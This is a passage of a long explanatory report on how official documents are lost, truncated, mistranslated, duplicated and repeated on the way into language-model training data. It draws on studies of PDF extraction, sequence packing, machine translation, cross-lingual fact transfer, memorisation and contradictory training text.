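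Hugging Face had much less success with FinePDFs, whose addresses came from crawls between 2013 and early 2025. Of the 303 million truncated files it had to replace, the team retrieved 162 million, but only 137 million of those were PDFs, so it replaced 45 per cent. The success rate was lower for older crawls, and the team had not expected "the ratio of dead links to be so drastic". The files it failed to replace made up roughly a tenth of all the PDFs in the pool. Their share of the text was probably larger, because truncated files in Foppiano's collection held 2.74 times as much text as the average PDF.

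Dead links are a particular problem for institutions that reorganise their websites, merge or close. If the port agency moves its reports to a new address, a second download from the old address fails, but a mirror on a university server may still work, so the result again depends on who copied the report.

A second download also returns whatever is at the address today, so if the agency has replaced its 2019 report with a 2024 revision, the developer receives the revision. FinePDFs labels each document with the date of the original crawl, so the new text could appear in the dataset under the old date.

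Researchers can also use web archives. Huang and colleagues drew on the End of Term Web Archive, which has collected US federal websites at the end of every presidential administration since 2004. Preparing ten million of its PDFs for search cost about $1,500 in computing, but this covered only short files with readable text.

Common Crawl could also avoid truncating PDFs when it crawls them. Keeping every PDF from the 2021 crawl whole would have added 7.7 TiB to the archive, while a 5 MiB limit would have added 3.4 TiB. Foppiano recommends a separate rule for large PDFs because raising the general limit helps least with the longest files. In 2022, Nagel had suggested varying the limit by file type.

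### Losses in extraction and filtering

Even a complete copy of a long report can fail a test that short documents usually pass. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared the PDFs for Olmo 3, they used a simpler program for any page on which their main extraction program failed. If this happened on more than one page in 250, they discarded the document. The port report has 200 pages, so a single failure would exclude it. If the main program failed at random on one page in a thousand, a five-page leaflet would have a 0.5 per cent chance of exclusion and the port report would have an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

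FinePDFs keeps a document even when some of its pages fail, and Hugging Face warns in its description of the dataset that some documents have missing pages. Hugging Face ran every re-downloaded file through a model that transcribes page images, then removed pages where the model ran out of space, repeated itself or failed. The port report would have gone through this process because it is over the size limit. When pages are removed, the remaining text continues with no sign of a gap, except perhaps a jump in the table numbers.

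Tables and charts are at risk even on pages that the software can read. For PDFs with readable text, Hugging Face's extractor could not read words inside images, and the clean-up deleted chart labels that consisted mostly of numbers. The team also tested four ways of handling tables, and the models trained on text with no tables scored best. A developer who followed those scores would have deleted every accident table in the port report. The team suspected that the result was partly due to only two of its tests requiring a model to understand tables, so it chose the second-best method, which repairs only the tables with obvious faults.

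Clean-up that removes repeated headers and footers can also remove footnotes. If an agency printed "Covers ports with full records only" at the foot of every page of statistics, the clean-up could delete that caveat because it appears on every page.

Whether a web page reaches the training data depends heavily on which program extracts its text. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common extraction programs on the same pages and applied identical filters to the results. Of the pages that survived, 61 per cent did so with only one program. On 27 per cent of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one program accounted for at least 60 per cent of those pages. An agency could therefore be well represented in one model's training data and nearly absent from another's because the developers used different extraction programs.

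The three programs also treat tables differently. Trafilatura is meant to preserve them but can lose the contents of cells, resiliparse keeps the contents but sometimes merges columns, and jusText generally removes tables. Li and colleagues trained models on pages with tables and then tested them with questions about other tables. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. A model trained without the added table pages scored 1.1, so the model trained on jusText's output learned almost nothing about tables from those pages. No program was consistently better on general language tests, which helps explain why developers had treated the choice as unimportant.

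### Previews, excerpts and separate chapters

Some partial copies are made deliberately. Hugging Face found many "bait" PDFs, which attract people searching for a free document but contain mostly keywords and perhaps a few real pages. A filter for these and other junk removed about 50 million English files, or 14 per cent of those that reached it. The filter scored the beginning of each file, and also the end of longer files, and kept the better score. A clean excerpt from a real report would pass, because the filter tested the quality of the writing and not its completeness.

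Institutions also publish fragments of their own documents. Many put a report's summary on a web page and the full text in a linked PDF. The web page is small and easy to extract, so it can reach the training data without the PDF. Others divide a long report into one file per chapter. The sample record in Hugging Face's description of FinePDFs comes from volume 95 of the *IARC Monographs*, in which the International Agency for Research on Cancer assesses whether substances can cause cancer. The record contains a list of contents and a note to the reader that the inclusion of a substance in the series "does not imply that it is a carcinogen". The file's name suggests that it is one of several parts of the volume. If so, the assessments are in other files, and a model can train on them without the note.

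Reports usually put their findings first and their methods, exceptions and technical annexes later. Dissenting opinions generally follow a court's main judgment, and a committee's minority statement often comes after its recommendations. A copy that stops early therefore tends to make the institution sound more certain or more united than it was. Nobody knows how often this happens to official reports, because dataset statistics include missing files and tokens but not missing caveats. Deduplication seldom helps, since software rarely matches a half-length copy to the full text.

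### Splitting documents into training sequences

The remaining text still has to fit into windows of fixed length. For years the usual method was to join all the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result at regular intervals. This splits short documents as well as long ones. A news item of 700 tokens has about a 34 per cent chance of being split if the windows hold 2,048 tokens, and about a 9 per cent chance if they hold 8,192.

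Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* that these cuts teach models to make unsupported statements. Their example is a news report about an earthquake, followed by a summary that says it happened on Monday morning. If the cut falls between the report's mention of the day and the summary, the model trains on the summary without the text that supports its date. With enough such examples, it may learn to supply details that its context does not contain.

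They illustrate the effect with a sequence of zeros and ones. The first digit is random, and each later digit matches it with probability p. If p is 0.9, a model that can see the first digit predicts each later one correctly 90 per cent of the time. If a cut has removed the first digit, the model has only a 50 per cent chance of guessing the next one. It then predicts the following digit correctly 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and its accuracy gradually approaches 90 per cent as it sees more. If p is only 0.6, the 82 per cent falls to 52 per cent, and recovery takes much longer. A cut therefore does little lasting harm when the remaining text soon repeats what was removed. An annex that restates the 40 per cent finding before qualifying it would suffer less than one that begins "this figure excludes".

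Their remedy, best-fit packing, avoids every unnecessary cut:

1. Split only the documents that are longer than the window.
2. Sort all the resulting pieces from longest to shortest.
3. Put each piece into the window with the least remaining space that can still hold it, or open a new window if none can.

In their illustration, five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens must fit into windows of 8 tokens. Joining the documents and cutting the result every 8 tokens splits three of them. Best-fit packing splits only the first and needs the same number of windows. On real collections, it increased the number of windows by less than 0.01 per cent.

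Ding and colleagues trained models with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 500 billion tokens of text, using each method.

| Test, with higher scores better | 2,048 tokens, joined and cut | 2,048 tokens, best-fit | 8,192 tokens, joined and cut | 8,192 tokens, best-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of news summaries to the article | 32.8 | 39.6 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
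| Answers from a passage that contradicts what the model learned | 45.6 | 51.0 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| Reading comprehension, average of eight tests | 46.7 | 48.9 | 47.1 | 49.0 |

The gain in faithful summaries was large with short windows but not statistically significant on this measure with longer ones. Lengthening the window improved faithfulness more than changing the packing did. The paper's headline result, a reduction in unsupported output of up to 58.3 per cent, comes from computer code and does not directly measure the effect on prose. The share of generated programs that used an undefined name fell from 9.52 to 3.97 per cent.

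A smaller result is more relevant to institutions. With short windows, best-fit packing raised the score on a set of difficult science questions from 43.9 to 46.7, but made no significant difference on an easier set. The difficult set contained more facts that rarely occur together in text. Ding and colleagues suggest that a common fact survives a cut because other documents repeat it whole, while a rare fact may not be repeated elsewhere. By that reasoning, the port agency's finding would survive because thirty news items repeat it, but the caveat could be lost. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence that rarity was the reason.

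Recent projects have adopted best-fit packing, but the underlying limit remains. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes packing documents this way into windows of 8,192 tokens. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents another model, reports using the method in the middle and final stages of training. In the final stage, which uses example conversations, the team left out any example longer than its window of 65,536 tokens. Arbitrary cuts remain common when developers train an existing model on additional text, according to *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (2025), which proposes keeping the parts of a long document in consecutive windows.

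The port report's summary and annex still end up in separate windows, because the report needs 16 windows however a developer packs them. *PRISM* (2026) describes an option to overlap the pieces of an overlong document, so that some text at the end of one piece appears again in the next. That could keep a table together with a footnote on the following page, but not a summary with an annex nearly 200 pages later.

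## Machine-translated copies

The shipping portal's Portuguese text of the port report is a machine-translated copy, meaning that a program produced it without the issuer's approval. It has all 200 pages, including the annex, but every sentence has new wording and could contain a mistake.

### Official translations

An official translation is one that the issuer publishes as its own, and its legal weight varies. EU legislation is equally authentic in all 24 official languages, so the Portuguese text of a regulation is itself the law, and a court that finds a discrepancy compares the language versions without giving priority to the English one. When a national ministry posts an English translation of a statute online, the translation is usually for information only, and the original remains binding.

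The web address doesn't reliably show whether a text is machine-translated. Some public bodies offer automatic translations of their own pages, so machine-translated text can appear at the issuer's address.

### Deduplication across languages

FineWeb's deduplication counts shared runs of five words, and the English report and its Portuguese translation share almost none. The software may not compare them at all, because FineWeb2 removes duplicates within each language separately (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*).

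Two translations into the same language can also both survive deduplication. Suppose two portals translate a document with different programs, and the results differ in one word in ten, evenly spaced. Half of the five-word sequences would then differ, giving a similarity of one third, and FineWeb's deduplication settings would match the two texts about 0.2 per cent of the time. An agency that publishes only in Portuguese could therefore appear in an English dataset as several machine translations, while the language filter removes the original.

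### How much of the web is translated

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement of how much web text is machine-translated. Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. Its makers had used a model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired sentences in different languages whose numbers were nearly the same, since these are probably translations of each other. Thompson and colleagues joined the pairs into groups, so that an English sentence with a Spanish match and a Portuguese match formed a group of three. The groups contain 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

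In those snapshots, 9.4 per cent of English sentences and 17.5 per cent of French sentences had a translation somewhere in the data. These figures include human translations and count originals as well as their translations, so they are not shares of machine-translated text.

To estimate how much of the text was machine-translated, the team used a program to score translation quality. Translations that existed in only two languages scored 74.5 on average, compared with 68.3 for those in eight or more. The team took this drop as strong evidence that software had produced most of the text that exists in many languages. A translated sentence in one of the ten languages with the most text existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least.

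Machine translations make up a larger share of the text in small languages partly because those languages have fewer pages of their own. If a website translates a million pages into each of 50 languages, those pages make up 1 per cent of a language that has 99 million pages of its own, and half of a language that has one million. The source text is often poor as well. The team took a sample of short sentences of opinion and conversation that existed in many languages and searched the web for them. Most came from low-quality English articles, probably written to earn advertising revenue, such as one with six tips for new boat owners.

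Official text is less common among sentences that appear in many languages. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic and classed 7.2 per cent of those that existed in two languages as law and government, compared with 4.8 per cent of those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues suggest using the number of languages to filter out bad translations. That would be risky for official documents, because the filter could also remove an EU regulation published in 24 languages.

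### Counts for single languages

Newer measurements each cover a single language or site, and their results vary widely. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a multilingual dataset built from Common Crawl. They searched web addresses for language codes that marked a page as one of many automatic translations of the same site, and checked hundreds of domains and sampled pages by hand. At least 29.8 per cent of the documents appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9 per cent were Hebrew texts that the language filter had mistaken for Yiddish. Only 42.2 per cent came from known Yiddish sources.

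Slovak, which has about five million speakers, seems to be better off. Šuppa and colleagues used an AI agent to look for defects in the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb2. The agent flagged 73,835 of them, or 0.28 per cent, as possible machine translations, all from web addresses that begin with "slo.". A native speaker who judged 14 of these pages without knowing where they came from found one defective, about the same rate as in a random sample. But the speaker was looking for text that was junk or not Slovak, so a fluent machine translation would have passed.

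Training data for the smallest languages depends heavily on Wikipedia. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70 per cent of them more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition and began by deleting almost everything in it. One Greenlandic article had given Canada's population as 41. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's audit of the Inuktitut edition found machine-translated portions in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences.

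*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) gives a more systematic count, based on the revision histories of 889 articles. It flagged articles that people had started with Wikipedia's translation tool or that appeared to be mainly the work of bots. These made up 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent in Hindi and 7 per cent or less in most European editions. A flagged article can still be good, since people can correct the tool's draft before publishing it.

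Errors are not always corrected. In early 2026, Wikipedia editors restricted some contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations had added errors, according to a 404 Media report quoted in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026).

### Recognising a machine translation

Developers have to recognise machine translations before they can label or remove them. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested whether language models can do this with EU legislation, using the EU's professional translations as the human examples. They had seven programs translate the same source sentences into English, then asked three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) whether a person or a machine had translated each sentence.

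The models caught only 16 to 23 per cent of the machine translations. They also labelled 26 to 32 per cent of the professional translations as machine-made, so they were more likely to give that label to a person's translation than to a machine's. In a version of the test with worked examples, the models caught about 45 per cent of the worst translations and 16 per cent of the best, pooled over several languages and kinds of text. This is partly reassuring, since the best translations presumably do the least damage.

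Smaller models trained for the task did better, especially on passages of up to 300 tokens. On English legislative passages, one of them caught 94 per cent of machine translations from programs it had seen in training and 85 per cent from programs it had not. Judging by its overall accuracy, it also flagged roughly three in ten of the professional translations. A developer who used it as a filter would delete a large part of the EU's official text along with the machine translations. The team also couldn't rule out that some human translators had started from a machine draft.

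### Errors that matter to institutions

Translation software can translate an institution's name as an ordinary word. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone, who once received a Spanish document that mentioned "asma de la cadera", or asthma of the hip. The original English was "HIP's asthma program", where HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan. When Livingstone gave ChatGPT the same phrase in 2025, it kept the name. But old translations stay online after the software improves, and a crawler may collect them again years later.

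Other mistakes could do more harm in official text, though it is unclear how often current software makes them there. The Portuguese verb "deve" can mean "must" or "should", so a requirement that an operator inspect a crane could come out in English as a recommendation. Dropping a single "not" could turn the port agency's caveat into a claim that the figure covers every port. Legal terms may also have everyday meanings. In a French judgment, "prescription" is often a time limit for bringing a claim, but a careless translation could turn it into a medical prescription.

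Researchers have measured the amount of machine translation in training data much better than its effect on model output. Thompson and colleagues argue that it could make models less fluent and more prone to hallucination, but they did not train a model to test this. Katz and colleagues trained a model on a cleaner Yiddish collection, and it produced more natural Yiddish than general multilingual models, whose output was often too close to German or read like a translation. That result concerns style, and the models' training also differed in other ways. A bad translation could plausibly cause a model to misstate an agency's rule, but none of these experiments tested that.

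### Deliberately translated training text

Some developers machine-translate training text on purpose, because many languages have too little of it. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, translated English web pages, encyclopedia articles and other text into Indonesian and Tamil. They trained some models only on text by native writers, and others on the translations followed by a smaller amount of native text. These are the scores of their largest models, with 774 million parameters:

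| Test, with higher scores better | Indonesian, native only | Indonesian, translated then native | Tamil, native only | Tamil, translated then native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 57.4 | 54.5 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Recognising positive and negative opinions | 63.7 | 63.7 | 86.2 | 92.1 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 56.6 | 61.4 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Recognising toxic language | 54.7 | 48.3 | not tested | not tested |

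The mixed Indonesian model roughly matched or outscored the native-only one on two of the four tests, with less than a quarter as much native text (1.0 billion tokens against 4.3 billion). The mixed Tamil model outscored its native-only counterpart on all three tests with half as much native text, even though the translation program was very weak in Tamil. The program scored 4.6 in Tamil on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 38.7 in Indonesian.

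The comparison slightly favours translation. The mixed Tamil model was trained on 7.3 billion tokens in total and the native-only model on 5.0 billion. Velasco and Roque also prepared all the models for the last three tests with machine-translated examples, which may help a model already trained on a lot of translated text. They attribute the poor result on toxic language to cultural nuance, which a translation from English doesn't supply. They cite several other studies that found translated text about as useful as native text, including *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025).

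A developer who deliberately translates training data chooses the source text, filters the output, knows which documents are translations and can finish training on native writing. The developer has none of these controls when a crawler picks up the shipping portal's copy. The tests also measure language skill, so they aren't evidence that a translation preserves what an agency decided.

People can check the facts if they have the time. *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language*, from the National Library of Wales, describes a project that used AI to produce about 1,000 Welsh Wikipedia texts, which people then checked. Almost all needed small corrections, but the whole process took a fraction of the time needed to write them from scratch.

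### Whether facts carry over between languages

If a model could use everything it had learned in one language when answering in another, the language of a report would matter much less. A model that had learned the caveat from the port agency's English annex would give it to someone who asked in Portuguese.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They removed information about the subjects of 500 facts from Persian web text, then continued training an English-trained model on that text. They tested each fact in both languages, with one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones. For a fact about where somebody died, the wrong answers were other cities likely to be connected to that person. The table gives the share of facts that each model got right in Persian, out of those it got right in English.

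| Persian training text | Also correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Every sentence that names the subject removed | 39.9% |
| Only sentences with both subject and answer removed | 48.9% |
| Nothing removed | 59.7% |
| Similar amount of other text removed | 61.6% |

Learning Persian from text about other subjects raised the score by about 12 percentage points, a sign that some facts carry over. Persian text about the subjects added another 20. The last row rules out that the models did worse simply because they had less training text. Removing only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer was much less effective, probably because a model can also connect names in neighbouring sentences.

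Facts about well-known subjects carried over best. On subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English data, the score stayed close to that of the model that had read no Persian. On those with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, it was 46 to 51 per cent. The score was 25.0 per cent on Iranian and other Persian-related subjects, which typically had only 284 English mentions, compared with 41.5 per cent on subjects known worldwide. A specialised agency is likely to be closer to the subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions.

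When the team replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that named the subject but gave no information about it, Persian accuracy over all 500 facts fell from 32.4 to 28.0 per cent. They suggest that the model may have learned a shallow representation of the subject in Persian that weakened what it knew from English, or that the repetitive sentences caused the drop.

These models had only 572 million parameters, and Persian shares neither its script nor much vocabulary with English. Portuguese should be an easier case. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that transfer begins early in training and keeps getting stronger, and that languages in the Latin script benefit more broadly. A name such as Paris is the same in English and French. But size alone may not solve the problem. Goldman and colleagues (2025), cited by Oji and colleagues,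 found that larger models recalled more facts but were not much better at sharing them across languages.

*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) argues that a model's ability to use a fact in a second language depends on the language in which the fact was originally available. This may be one reason models can answer questions about China differently in Chinese and in English. The same dependence gives the shipping portal's unapproved copy some value. If the thirty news items are in English and no official Portuguese translation exists, that copy may be the only Portuguese text from which a model could learn the caveat in the annex.

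## How repetition affects memory and belief

Copies that survive data cleaning matter only if repetition changes what a model does with a text. Repetition might lead a model to recite the port agency's summary sentence, to answer a newly worded question about crane accidents correctly, or to keep answering 40 per cent even though other documents in its training data give 25. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, which is strong for recitation, good for answering questions and limited for belief.

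### Reciting repeated text

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured how repeated text in training data affects recitation. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on C4 as released, one on C4 without its near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Each model then generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. The researchers counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. After one pass through the data, copied tokens made up 1.9 per cent of the output of the model trained on the original C4, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 per cent for the models trained on deduplicated text, a reduction of at least tenfold. After a second pass, the reduction was between six- and ninefold.

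Some of the repeated text was worthless. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred more than 61,000 times in C4. In RealNews, a dataset of news pages, 13.6 per cent of the documents were near-duplicates, and many were copies of an article that several sites had published with slightly different formatting. Lee and colleagues also warn that text giving attribution often recurs across documents, so removing repeated passages could delete the attribution and leave the content. They didn't test this. If the thirty news items about the port report all ended with the same long paragraph about the agency, that paragraph could be deleted.

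Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how recitation grows with the number of copies. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile, the public dataset those models trained on. The passages, in groups of 1,000, had between 2 and 900 copies each. The researchers gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and called the passage extractable if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly.

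The extractable share rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 added about as much as going from 50 to 500. The models rarely recited passages with only a few copies. Longer prompts also raised the share. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens, and 65 per cent after 450. GPT-2, which had trained on different data, served as a check that the models weren't just good at guessing. Given the same prompts, it completed about 6 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

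Both teams tested 50-token sequences. The port agency's summary sentence is much shorter, so their results don't show how many copies a model would have to train on to recite it.

Newer models still recite text from their training data. heise online's *Autocomplete* describes Stanford research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 could, with the right prompts, reproduce large parts of a Harry Potter novel almost word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) traces recited passages back to the training data of Comma, a model trained on the open Common Pile dataset. When Comma recited a passage without a prompt, the passage's opening occurred at least 100 times in the data in 40 per cent of cases and only once in 18 per cent. Repetition therefore makes recitation more likely, but a model can also recite text that appears only once in its training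 data.

The number of copies of a text also predicts whether a model will recite it after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), a study of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, counts of exact and near-duplicates captured most of the memorisation in heavily duplicated data.

### Altered copies

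Reprints are seldom identical, so it matters how much an altered copy counts compared with an exact one. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and added some of them, along with altered copies, to the training data of existing models. They then measured how reliably they could tell from a model's probabilities which passages it had trained on, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones. If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy.

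| How the copy differs from the original | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Pieces reordered, so that 10% of token pairs change places | about 0.53 |
| Half of all tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Whole passage reworded by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. When the team replaced 10 per cent of the tokens with words that fitted the sentence, a copy had an effect of 0.65, compared with 0.54 when the replacements were random words. The reworded passages that happened to keep the most of the original wording had the largest effect.

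The port agency's draft and final summary sentences differ in one word out of ten, the number. If the result carries over to such short text, each sentence strengthens a model's memory of the shared words "new inspection rules cut crane accidents by". Because a different number follows in each version, a model could reproduce those words reliably and still give either figure.

Deduplication leaves many altered copies in place. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a dataset whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times, and estimated that each also had around 4,000 near-copies that differed by no more than 14 edits per 100 tokens. Many came from templates, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes, which differ mainly in the name and a few details. Removing every passage that matched a 50-token run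 would still have left about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits. The team chose these passages because they were heavily repeated, so the figures don't show how common near-copies are for ordinary text.

### Translations and rewordings in larger models

The models in those tests had between roughly 1 and 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond more to meaning. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 web documents and their translations into Chinese, French and German, and calculated how training on each text would change a model's internal numbers. In weaker models, the changes from an original and its translation were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English documents. In stronger models, they were consistently more alike. For a strong model, training on the shipping portal's Portuguese text would therefore be more like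 training on the English report again.

This doesn't contradict the finding about wording. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model remembered an exact passage after training, while Kazdan and colleagues compared single adjustments and didn't check what a model remembered afterwards. A translation could reinforce a report's claim in a model without helping the model recite the English sentence.

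Kazdan and colleagues also give a formula for how much a model can gain from texts that share a meaning. Let ρ be the fraction of the adjustment that depends on meaning and not on wording. If n texts all mean the same thing but differ in wording, the formula reduces to

effective number of texts = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

Thirty rewordings of the port agency's finding would give a model as much information as 7.7 separate texts if ρ were 0.1, and as much as 1.9 if it were 0.5. Since ρ rises as models improve, a better model gets less new information from the same thirty rewordings. But the shared part of each adjustment still pushes the model towards the same claim, so the adjustments add up.

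### How often a fact appears

A model that can recite a sentence may still be unable to answer questions using the fact it contains. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether models answer questions better when more training documents contain the relevant fact. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of questions with about ten relevant documents and over 55 per cent of those with about 10,000.

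Questions about rare facts do not appear to be harder in themselves, because people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in models. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again after deleting all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30 per cent of the dataset. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers. The model had done badly on questions with few relevant documents even before the deletions.

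The count of matching documents is rough. Of the 300 that the team read, only 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained part of that information. A reprint also counts the same as an independent account, so the results can't show whether a model learns more from thirty separate investigations than from thirty copies of one.

An institution that is poorly covered in one developer's dataset can't expect another's to make up for it. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts in five datasets and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that was rare in one was usually rare in the others. They also estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well from memory. They extrapolated from models that are now old, but a 2026 review of the research, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language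 Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia), concludes that larger models do better on average and still fail persistently on rare and specialised knowledge.

About thirty documents connect the port agency with the 40 per cent figure, and perhaps two connect it with the caveat. Both counts are small by these standards, but the caveat's is much closer to the level at which models mostly fail.

### How a model gains and loses a fact

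In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through training. They had a model write passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the training data while OLMo, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, continued its pretraining. Depending on the setup, each passage appeared ten times in identical form, ten times in different wordings, or only once. The repeats came 100 training steps apart.

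The team then removed the ending from each test sentence and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending. Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some reworded it, and others combined information from several sentences in it.

Each encounter with a passage raised the probability of the test sentences within a few steps, and the probability then fell until the next encounter. Ten identical copies raised it more than ten rewordings did, even for test sentences that were worded differently. But the gain from identical copies usually faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two setups had reached a similar level. The gain from rewordings clearly lasted longer at the two earlier stages of pretraining tested. At the latest stage this advantage had mostly disappeared, and for sentences that combined information it was reversed.

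Chang and colleagues suggest that models have a "learnability threshold" for how often a fact must recur. If the fact comes up again before the model has lost what it gained from the last exposure, the gains accumulate and the model eventually gives the fact as its answer. With longer gaps, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, and more training doesn't help. This hypothesis comes from short experiments, but it would explain why models fail on rare facts even after seeing them several times.

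It also shows that thirty news items might have little effect. In a training run of six trillion tokens, like Olmo 3's, thirty mentions would be 200 billion tokens apart on average, whereas the repeats in the experiment were roughly 400 million tokens apart. Two mentions of the caveat would be three trillion tokens apart. A model might retain neither the finding nor the caveat. If it retains only one, that will probably be the finding.

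### Thirty reprints compared with thirty rewordings

If all thirty news sites had published one agency story unchanged, deduplication would remove most of the copies, but it would keep all thirty articles if thirty journalists had each written the story in their own words.

By Shilov and colleagues' measurements, thirty rewordings strengthen a model's memory of the original wording as much as four to ten exact copies do. Chang and colleagues found that ten rewordings ended up teaching a model the fact about as well as ten exact copies. Deduplication therefore removes exact copies, which contribute most to recitation, but keeps rewordings, which teach a claim about as well. A developer could completely stop a model from reciting the news coverage and still leave the 40 per cent figure thirty times as prevalent in the training data as it would be with one article.

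The actual news items in the port example fall between these cases. Deduplication keeps them, as it does rewordings, but they repeat the same sentence word for word, as reprints do.

### Contradictory training text

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics to study what happens when training documents disagree. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

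In one dataset, each wrong solution contained its own random error, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, every wrong solution to the same type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

After training, Krestnikov gave each model a problem and compared the probabilities of the possible solutions:

share of correct solution = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

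A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability. Researchers have more often compared the correct solution with a single wrong one, which makes models look better than they are. If a problem has ten possible errors, a model with no preference gives the correct solution 50 per cent and each error 5 per cent, so it rates the correct solution as more likely in every comparison. The largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) chose correctly in 87.4 per cent of such comparisons, but gave the correct solution only 59.0 per cent of the probability.

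| Parameters | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The smallest models scored low because they gave much of their probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in the data, not because they preferred the mistakes in it. In a related test with no false solutions in the training text, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer only 64.1 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for one with 86 million. The scores against the false rule were slightly under 50 per cent mainly because its solutions were shorter, and shorter text gets more probability. Where the lengths were equal, the scores were between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

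The 86-million-parameter model modestly favoured correct solutions over those with random errors, but not over those that consistently followed one false rule. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results. They favoured correct solutions in 54.5 to 56.8 per cent of comparisons with random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent of comparisons with one false rule.

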